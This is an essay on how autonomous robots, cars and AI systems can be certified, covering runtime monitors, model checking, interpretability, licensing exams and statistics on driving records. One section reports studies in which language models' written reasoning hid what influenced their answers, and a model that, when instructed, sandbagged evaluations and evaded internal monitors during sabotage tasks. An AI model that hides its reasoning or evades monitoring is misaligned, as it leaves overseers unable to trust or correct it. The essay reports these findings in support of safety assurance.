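In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, a standard for car hazards that occur when nothing is broken. ISO (2022) defines this kind of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These may lie in the specification, if it omits something the vehicle needs to do, or in the performance of the electronics and software. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions.

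An insufficiency can remain hidden until particular circumstances, called triggering conditions, expose it. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes them as features of a driving scenario that start a reaction in the system and may lead to a hazardous event. If the delivery robot's specification had covered only permanent corners, for example, the bag by the desk would have been a triggering condition. The robot could then have worked as specified and still caused a collision.

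The standard explicitly covers decisions, with a clause on insufficiencies and triggering conditions in planning algorithms that is separate from the one on sensors and actuators. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration applied the standard's 2019 forerunner to a generic level 3 motorway system. It analysed how the system changed lanes and stayed centred in a lane, and identified potential hazards and triggering events.

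Like Decision Safety Analysis, the standard relies on developers to find the circumstances in which a design falls short. It also recommends scenario-based testing to estimate the remaining risk. Developers can therefore discover a bad decision they hadn't predicted, but only if the tests happen to include the condition that triggers it.

### A simple checker for a complex controller

A monitor can guard against some decisions that nobody predicted, because it can work without information about why the machine made them. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. In this design, a high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally runs the machine but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simple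 enough for engineers to verify but usually performs less well. A monitor selects which controller runs the machine.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. Suppose that the safe controller in a delivery robot does nothing but brake. If the robot is moving at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a* and needs time *t* to react, it travels this distance before it stops:

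*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 0.5 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.2 m to stop. At 0.25 m/s, the speed that Osborne and colleagues require near blind corners, it needs about 11 cm. The monitor brakes as soon as the clear space ahead shrinks to the stopping distance for the robot's current speed. If the measurements are right and the brakes work, the robot won't run into a stationary object, however bad its neural network's decisions are.

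This guarantee is valuable because it doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network. In practice, it is hard to calculate when the safe controller can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off in when to calculate this limit. Calculating it in advance takes little computing power, but the limit then has to allow for every circumstance, so it restricts the machine more than necessary. Calculating it during operation can be more precise but may overload a small computer. The paper proposes doing part of the calculation in advance. In one experiment, this method kept a vehicle's sideways deviation below the permitted 1 m, and the monitor switched to a safe controller about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. When the researchers moved from simulation to physical hardware, they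 had to add safety margins for effects their model had left out.

The monitor also depends on its sensors. If it uses the same camera as the neural network and the camera misses a glass door, neither will respond. Hawkins and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of the components it checks, although they allow it to use the same inputs. Duplicating a component doesn't solve the problem, because the copies can share a design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail together.

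In September 2024, representatives of six UK regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what evidence they would expect for autonomous inspection robots. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report that the evidence should include tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. But the participants also said it was a challenge to evaluate the safety of the robot's decisions, so they evidently didn't think an independent safety system was enough.

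One of the workshop's case studies was a robot that takes photographs in a radioactive room. A separate software agent checks whether the robot follows its safety rules and corrects it if it doesn't. Engineers use mathematical proof to verify this agent. The design assumes that radiation in the room stays stable after the robot enters, a condition the agent's rules might not cover.

### Self-certification

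A machine could also monitor the assumptions behind its own certificate by checking whether it is still within the bounds for which it was certified. Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed this in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018). They called it self-certification, a term that in ordinary regulation means a manufacturer declares its own product compliant. If the machine detects that its certificate may no longer apply, it can take action, but it can't issue itself a new one.

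The design gives the machine a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from its certification, and a self model, which describes its components and how they should behave. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second and its rate drops to 10, the machine can identify the sensor as faulty. A sensor that reports at the right rate but gives wrong values is harder to detect.

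Fisher and his co-authors illustrate this with a drone that has to send its flight status to the operator at least once a second. They write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□ ◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The box means "always" and the diamond means "within one second". The self model adds that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the drone detects damage to the antenna, a monitor derives that the drone can't send and reports a violation of the rule.

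This conclusion is too strong. The self model implies only that the drone has lost at least one of the two abilities, and it might still be able to send. The paper itself later considers a drone that has lost only reception and can still meet the rule. If the drone can't meet the rule, it may be able to reconfigure its software, and in the worst case it has to make an emergency landing. Such a false alarm is usually safer than a missed failure, but it could lead to an unnecessary landing. The example shows that engineers need to check the monitor's reasoning as well as the controller's.

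A Simplex monitor protects a guarantee in the kind of assume-guarantee contract that Fiazza and Fiorini recommend, and self-certification can check the assumptions. The 2018 paper describes an architecture, not a finished system. The first monitors were expected to be written by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents from which software can't easily extract the rules.

### Bad choices within the limits

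A monitor can miss a bad decision if the machine stays within its limits. Suppose an insulin pump is allowed to deliver between 0.5 and 4 units an hour. The patient needs 3, but the pump delivers 1. A monitor that checks the rate will not raise an alarm. One that checks blood sugar will, but only after the patient's blood sugar has started to rise.

Developers can respond by giving the monitor more to check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing safety filters mainly check for problems such as collisions and leaving the road. A command can pass these checks and still make the journey impossible to complete. The paper's framework therefore tests whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

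Monitoring a decision works when checking it is easier than making it. It is hard to find the best route through a city, but much easier to check that a proposed route reaches the destination before the battery runs out. Other decisions are about as hard to check as to make. To check an insulin rate, the monitor would need its own model of how the patient responds to insulin. To check which duct a surgical robot is about to cut, it would have to identify the anatomy. In both cases the monitor would have to solve much the same problem as the controller, which would make it too complex to verify easily.

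According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a monitor gets its thresholds and the list of failures it should look for from testing, and its safety constraints from verification. If the developers never considered a condition such as swollen bowel during testing or verification, the monitor will have no limit for it.

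## How can a machine's decision-making be examined?

A runtime monitor can work without looking inside the controller. An examiner with access to the program can also study how the controller reaches its decisions, though how much this reveals depends on how the developers built it. If they wrote the decision rules by hand, software can check them exhaustively. If a neural network learned to decide from examples, there are no written rules to check, and the evidence is weaker.

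### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers so that examiners can check each one with methods that suit it. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control, such as keeping a drone level in a gust. The rules layer applies known rules to normal situations, such as waiting for clearance before taxiing. The principles layer takes over when no rule fits or when following one would do harm. Suppose a failing drone can either crash in a populated area or cross a geofence, a boundary it must normally respect, and come down on empty land. It should tell air traffic control and cross the geofence.

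| Layer | What an examiner can check | Main methods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Whether the controls stay stable and within physical limits | Mathematical proof, simulation, testing, monitors | A proof needs an accurate model of the physical world |
| Rules | Whether decisions always follow the rules | Model checking, mathematical proof, automated code analysis, testing, monitors | Somebody has to translate the rules into logic |
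| Principles | Whether the machine ranks bad outcomes in the agreed order | Model checking, if the program states the ranking explicitly | People have to agree on the ranking first |

The principles layer is the least developed. Researchers had used model checking on simple rankings of outcomes for unmanned aircraft, but in 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer.

One recommendation is to build the upper layers of an autonomous system as a "rational agent", a program that chooses its actions from explicitly recorded beliefs, goals and plans. An examiner can then find out why the machine did something as well as what it did. For example, a car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit on record, or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The two cases look the same to an observer but need different corrections.

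None of this works unless regulators say precisely what they want, and existing standards leave much to the reader's common sense. The UK's Rules of the Air run to some 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) concludes that it would not be practical to translate all of them into logic, partly because some passages have several possible meanings. Fisher and colleagues therefore ask regulators to specify four things for software:

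- the rules it must obey, and which of them may give way in an emergency;
- the overall result it should achieve, such as an airspace free of conflicts;
- what it must never do, even where this is too obvious to mention to a person;
- how much work it has to handle.

The last item prevents useless solutions. An automated air traffic controller could keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft.

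### Model checking a drone that loses its link

Model checking explores every state that a model of a system can reach and looks for any state or sequence that breaks a stated requirement. The following example is invented. A drone's decision program keeps track of whether it has lost its radio link and whether its battery is low. It is always in one of three modes: cruising, returning home or landing. It starts out cruising with a working link and a full battery, and it applies these rules whenever its sensors report:

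1. If the drone is cruising and has lost its link, start landing.
2. Otherwise, if the drone is cruising and its battery is low, return home.
3. Otherwise, stay in the current mode.

The requirement is that the drone must be landing whenever it believes it has lost its link:

□(**B** lost ⇒ landing)

The box again means "always", and **B** means the program has recorded something as true. There are 12 combinations of mode, link and battery. The model checker begins with the starting state, tries all four possible sensor reports, and repeats this for each new state it reaches until no more appear. It reaches nine states, two of which break the requirement. It then prints a sequence of steps leading to one of these two. In that sequence, the battery runs low and the drone turns for home. On the way it loses its link, but rule 1 applies only to a cruising drone, so it keeps flying.

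This route, called a counterexample, shows the developers what to correct. They change rule 1 to apply in every mode and run the checker again. The drone can now reach only seven states. The checker tries all four sensor reports in each state, 28 steps in total, and the requirement always holds. Every flight is a sequence of these steps, so the requirement holds for flights of any length. A test programme that tried a lost link and a low battery on separate flights would have missed the original fault.

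The proof covers only what the drone decides, given what it believes. To conclude that it starts landing whenever it has really lost its link, the examiner needs a further assumption about perception:

□(lost ⇒ **B** lost)

A physical landing also depends on the motors. A model's description of an action often includes assumptions about such physical conditions. In *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2020), for instance, the action "land" puts a drone on the ground at the next step without changing its location, so the description doesn't fit a drone that drifts in the wind on the way down.

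*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) states its assumptions separately so that anyone can inspect them. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. The model checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The team then assumed that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the person doesn't move, and derived that the robot will find the person. The proof fails if the person can move, because the person and the robot might never be in the same square at the same time.

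The requirement can also be inadequate. A drone that starts landing as soon as it takes off would satisfy the requirement above, as would one that lands on a motorway. Model checking can't supply a missing requirement, but Decision Safety Analysis may help people find it.

The method has found a real error in a larger program, an agent controlling a simulated unmanned aircraft. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked the agent against 23 requirements. Fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good judgement expected of a pilot, and the rest came from the Rules of the Air. They found that one version of the agent broke a requirement, traced the cause, corrected it and checked the requirement again. A rule about staying at least 500 feet from other aircraft was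 harder to check because they first had to add distance and time to the model. They offered the results as a proof of concept for certification evidence, and assumed that a remote pilot could take control at any point.

Program model checkers examine the same code that the agent will run, which avoids the risk that a model differs from the real software. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which describes this approach, also suggests translating the proved properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can check that they match what the system is supposed to do. The main limit is the number of states, which can become too large to search, a problem that *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls "state space explosion". For example, thirty yes-or-no beliefs give more than a billion combinations.

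### When perception is the weak point

Examiners can test the assumption about perception separately. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, made sensors fail in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used control programs for drones. They timed the failures for moments when the drone changes mode, such as from take-off to cruising, because programs are prone to mishandle errors then. Their tool found unsafe conditions 2.4 times as fast as the leading alternative and detected all five known bugs that the team had put back into the software.

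Perception is harder to check when it depends on a neural network, which can be wrong even when every sensor works. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the network with a table of how often it makes each kind of error, measured separately for different environmental conditions. A model checker can then calculate a limit on the probability that the whole system fails. The paper tests this method on a system that guides aircraft along taxiways and on a simulated racing car.

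Such a limit is only as reliable as the measured error rates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) points out that a model fitted to data may underestimate the network's errors, leading the checker to approve an unsafe system. Suppose the table lists a camera as missing one obstacle in 1,000, but in low winter sun it misses one in 100. The aircraft would be unsafe even though the calculation was correct. Model checking is therefore good evidence that a machine follows its rules, but much weaker evidence that it applies them to the right situation.

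### Learned decisions: interpretable models and black boxes

If a neural network makes the decision itself, its rules are contained in millions or billions of numbers that no one can read. Developers can avoid this problem by using an interpretable model of the kind Fiazza and Fiorini prefer, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation made afterwards can't match the black box completely, because then it would be the same model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She finds that they often do about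 as well on tables of data with meaningful entries, such as age or blood pressure.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from patient records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, but only because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of these patients. Doctors could see the error because the model consisted of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same records might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing, and its predictions would have looked accurate when tested on more records from that hospital.

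The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often been harmed by treatments that had a convincing theory behind them but didn't work. London concludes that accuracy and reliability, tested for a specific task, matter more than explanations. He would restrict each system to the tasks for which it has passed such tests.

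London could reply that the developers in the pneumonia example tested the wrong thing. The records show how well the model predicts deaths under existing care, but the hospital needs to know what happens to patients when it follows the model's advice, which a clinical trial could measure. This is a good answer where a trial is practical, but it is better to find the error by reading a rule than through deaths in a trial. A trial also provides little evidence about patients or equipment it didn't include. Reading the rules, however, reveals an error only if the reader recognises that a rule is wrong.

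Rudin's argument applies better to some parts of a robot than to others. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of data, but a surgical robot has to interpret images, where neural networks have a large advantage. Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot, which combines explicit rules with a neural network for locating the tumour, is a sensible compromise. An examiner could check the rules almost completely but would still have to test the neural network.

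Researchers can also look inside a neural network. They may train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether, for example, the structure in view is the bile duct. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information but not that the network uses it, so researchers also change the activity and observe whether the decision changes.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used such experiments to study one of the company's language models. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, including carrying the one. However, Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried. Methods like this can reveal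 a particular fault but can't yet show that a network is free of faults.

### Do a machine's stated reasons match its decisions?

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This record is useful to an examiner if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. But the addition example shows that a model's account of its own method can be false.

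In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. An examiner who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

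Simple hints may exaggerate the problem, because a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to work out. The models' reasoning then almost always showed that they were using the hint. Written reasoning is therefore more informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer models may not need to write as much.

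OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI's more detailed safety document, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

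These results come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to hide. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. This concession matters for certification because Astra behaves better in most tests, but its written reasoning gives examiners less information.

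Future designs could remove the written record altogether. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped Transformer, a neural network that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more of its work without writing text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, though not necessarily by Astra itself. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

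Some robots and cars also produce text before they act. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes a short account of what is affecting the car, then plans a path. In additional training, its developers rewarded the model when the account and the path agreed. A car that writes "yielding to the cyclist" while accelerating clearly has a fault, so checking for agreement is useful. But agreement doesn't prove that the words influenced the path, because the model could have based both directly on the same camera image.

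An examiner could test this by changing the text and leaving the image alone. If the written reason changes from "cyclist ahead" to "road clear" and the planned path stays the same, the text probably had little influence. In SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, the written instructions do control the movements, but they don't give reasons. Whether stated reasons help the surgeon or driver who reads them is separate from whether they are true.

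### Could a machine take a licensing examination?

People's decision-making is opaque too, yet authorities license doctors, pilots and drivers. Mary Cummings suggested a similar approach for machines in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2019), and Eric Bressman and colleagues raised the idea of licensing clinical AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026), Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. However, an exam can win the public's trust without being good evidence of safety.

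A driving test samples only a small part of what a driver must be able to do. It works because the examiner can take the rest for granted. Someone who handles a roundabout well will almost certainly recognise a child in a Halloween costume as a child, although no test includes one. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 18* (2026) describes a professional exam as one of several credentials, alongside completed education, that authorities verify before they let someone practise. For military pilots, according to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, full qualification is largely a commanding officer's act of trust in the decisions the pilot will make when conditions are not normal.

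Fisher and colleagues use human licensing as a source of requirements, but they would test the machine in scenarios where it has to use its knowledge of the rules rather than give it the same written exam. A written exam works for people because their memory is limited, so they have to understand the subject to answer the questions, whereas software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them.

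They would also list what pilot licensing assumes but never tests, such as that pilots can feel an unfamiliar vibration, don't want to die, and know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. In 2010 an engine exploded on a Qantas Airbus A380 and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Sensors don't report every fault that is obvious to a person, so developers would have to provide for such cases explicitly. Other parts of a human assessment, such as whether a pilot is impulsive or has too big an ego, may be unnecessary for software.

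Medical exams have shown that a test written for people can be misleading when given to a machine. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". A doctor who understood the question should still have been able to rule out the wrong options. The accuracy of several language models fell by more than 30 percentage points, which suggests that they had relied partly on familiar patterns. Newer models may do better, but the original exam scores alone would not have revealed this weakness.

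Testing a machine for much longer can make up for some of this. A driving examiner may see a candidate for less than an hour, while a developer can put a car's software through thousands of simulated situations, including ones too dangerous to try on a road. The developer can also repeat a situation with one detail changed, and the result applies to every car running the same software in the same conditions. Even so, Tate (2019) argues in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* that the normal sequence of tests can't effectively cover the decision processes such a system depends on.

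A machine's test result also stops being valid sooner than a person's, because a software update can change every decision that a self-driving car makes. Some systems also continue to learn after release. Tate, Grier and colleagues, in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, note that such a system may respond differently to the same input over time, which makes comprehensive testing impractical or impossible. They propose licensing based on evidence instead. A machine's licence would need to specify the software version that passed and the changes that require a new examination.

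## Is a record of safe behaviour enough?

A certifier could avoid most of these difficulties by ignoring how a machine decides. On this view, a certificate should depend only on how often the machine harms someone over many operations or journeys.

There are good reasons to think a record of safe behaviour is enough. Patients and passengers care more about whether a machine harms them than about how it reasons. A record of real use also covers hazards that no analyst listed. If a stitching robot kept choosing the wrong technique for swollen bowel, the leaks would appear in its record even if nobody had thought of swelling. A false explanation of the robot's choices can't improve that record. Regulators could also apply the same test to hand-written rules, a neural network and a human surgeon, which would remove the disparity that Fiazza and Fiorini complain about.

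### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails in each operation with probability *p*, and the result of one operation doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A certifier who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of *p* that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

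*p* ≈ 3/*n*

About 300 operations without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. If one operation fails, about 470 operations are needed to support a rate below 1%. The shortcut is too rough for very small samples such as the SRT-H robot's eight gallbladder procedures, for which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 31%.

The 95% means that a robot failing more often than the limit would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the robot has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

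*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It took the human rates from US statistics for 2013.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a single one, to match the human rate | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
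| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The last column gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence, which is more realistic because it allows for failures. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the distance listed there for deaths. The human death rate would also change in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

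In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal when a computer is driving, and about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Crash rates are a sensible measure if crashes lead to deaths about as often for machines as for people. But a car that rarely had minor collisions and occasionally failed to detect a lorry while travelling at full speed would have a low crash rate despite a high death rate.

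Disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the computer, are a worse substitute. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) warns that judging developers by miles per disengagement could discourage test drivers from stepping in when they should.

### What the calculation assumes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trials and that the trials are representative of later use. If the surgeons in a study of 300 operations operated on every inflamed bowel by hand, the robot's clean record would provide no evidence about inflamed bowels. Likewise, a delivery robot that ignores blind corners could earn a clean record in a building with few of them and still be dangerous elsewhere.

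The third assumption is that the trials are independent. A thousand trips along the same empty corridor are closer to one trial than to a thousand independent ones. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if it handles low sun badly, many of them could make the same mistake on the same afternoon. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this dependence by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous run has failed.

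Somebody also has to notice each failure and record it properly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either allow a car's planned movement or intervene. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the log lists four failures in 50,000 decisions without giving their type, the assessor can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A safe outcome after braking also doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and the answer depends on their model.

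### The limit for very high reliability

Some safety-critical systems must average less than one failure per billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need more than three centuries.

Requirements of this kind prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to examine whether engineers can show that software meets them. They concluded that the most demanding requirements are often near or beyond the limits of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can show they have achieved. The software may be that reliable, but testing alone can't establish it in any practical amount of time. Better statistics can't remove this limit, because a system that fails once in a billion hours and one that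 fails once in ten million will almost always both get through a year of testing without failing.

### Adding evidence about the design

Certifiers usually know something about a system before it enters service, and Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the operating record. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few certifiers could justify their choice of prior, and the result depends heavily on that choice when failures are rare.

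In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only an engineering target *ε* and a level of confidence *θ* that the design meets it. Of the prior distributions that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths per mile. The method assumes that the car is no better than this target in the good case. In the bad case, it places the car's death rate only just above the human rate, where it is hardest to detect. The odds in favour of the good case start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so the driving record must improve them by a factor of about 2.1. If *p* is the human death rate, the number of miles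 without a death is

*n* ≈ ln(19·(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

With *θ* at 90%, the required distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With *θ* at 10%, it is 476 million. The two approaches give the same distance when the assessor's starting confidence is roughly 50%. The formula also applies to surgery. If an assessor were 90% confident that a robot fails in only one operation in 10,000, about 75 operations without a failure, instead of 300, would support a failure rate below 1%.

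This gives certifiers a practical reason to examine how a machine decides. A proof that the rules are sound, or a simple monitor that engineers have verified, can raise *θ* before the first journey. But the 90% must be justified, and Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved safe in long use. Such a history is easier to find for a simple braking monitor than for a neural network that drives.

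Under the conservative method, if the assessor's only prior belief is about the target, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the target. Strong confidence in the design also does little to reduce the miles needed once deaths have occurred. Showing a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles even with *θ* at 90%, compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation.

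### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, has published a comparison that covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its own staff did the analysis, using crash reports that US law requires and methods from their peer-reviewed papers. They publish the data so others can repeat the analysis.

The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. The last column below comes from *Do time of day and day of week matter*, an earlier Waymo study of 127 million miles by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, which also adjusted for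 the time of day.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Reduction to June 2026 | Reduction to September 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% (77% to 88%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 86% (80% to 93%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 90% (78% to 100%) |

For common crashes, this is strong evidence. The differences are far too large to be chance, and modest errors in the baseline wouldn't reverse them. Insurance claims are also lower. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. However, the reinsurer Swiss Re did that study together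 with Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types across all US driverless operators, supports the same conclusion but doesn't measure crash rates.

The comparison does not show that the cars are safer than a good driver, because its baseline includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Waymo figures are for driving on surface streets in cities with little snow, by cars that can request help from a remote human. Analysts have also pointed to the company's reliance on roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

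The improvement is also uneven. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of their remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so we can't tell from these totals how often a car was hit after braking for something that wasn't there without examining the car's decisions.

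There is less evidence about the rarest outcomes. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the baseline. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large benefit, but Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with none would barely show that the cars match human drivers' fatality rate.

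Waymo offers indirect evidence instead. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, but a simulation of human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

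### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo used many versions of its software over its 271.3 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that, strictly, a test supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Koopman and colleagues explain that correcting a fault creates a new version, which may contain new faults, so testing would have to start again. They consider it infeasible to rely mainly on road tests for this reason.

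Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's driving record a developer can count towards a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor had 90% confidence in its design. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start, because the assessor had direct evidence about the old design but knows only how the new one probably compares with it.

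An examiner who can follow the decision process could close much of this gap. If an update changes one explicit rule, developers can check which decisions it affects and may be almost certain that the others stay the same. Retraining a neural network could change any of its decisions, so 80% confidence might be too high.

Waymo combines the miles from all versions because splitting them would leave too few for statistics. It argues that the combined record tests its process for approving releases. This is a good argument, since a long series of safe releases is evidence that the next one will be safe too. But that evidence depends on the approval process staying rigorous, so someone has to examine that process. Waymo itself uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough to go on the road, and later checks that judgement against the crash record.

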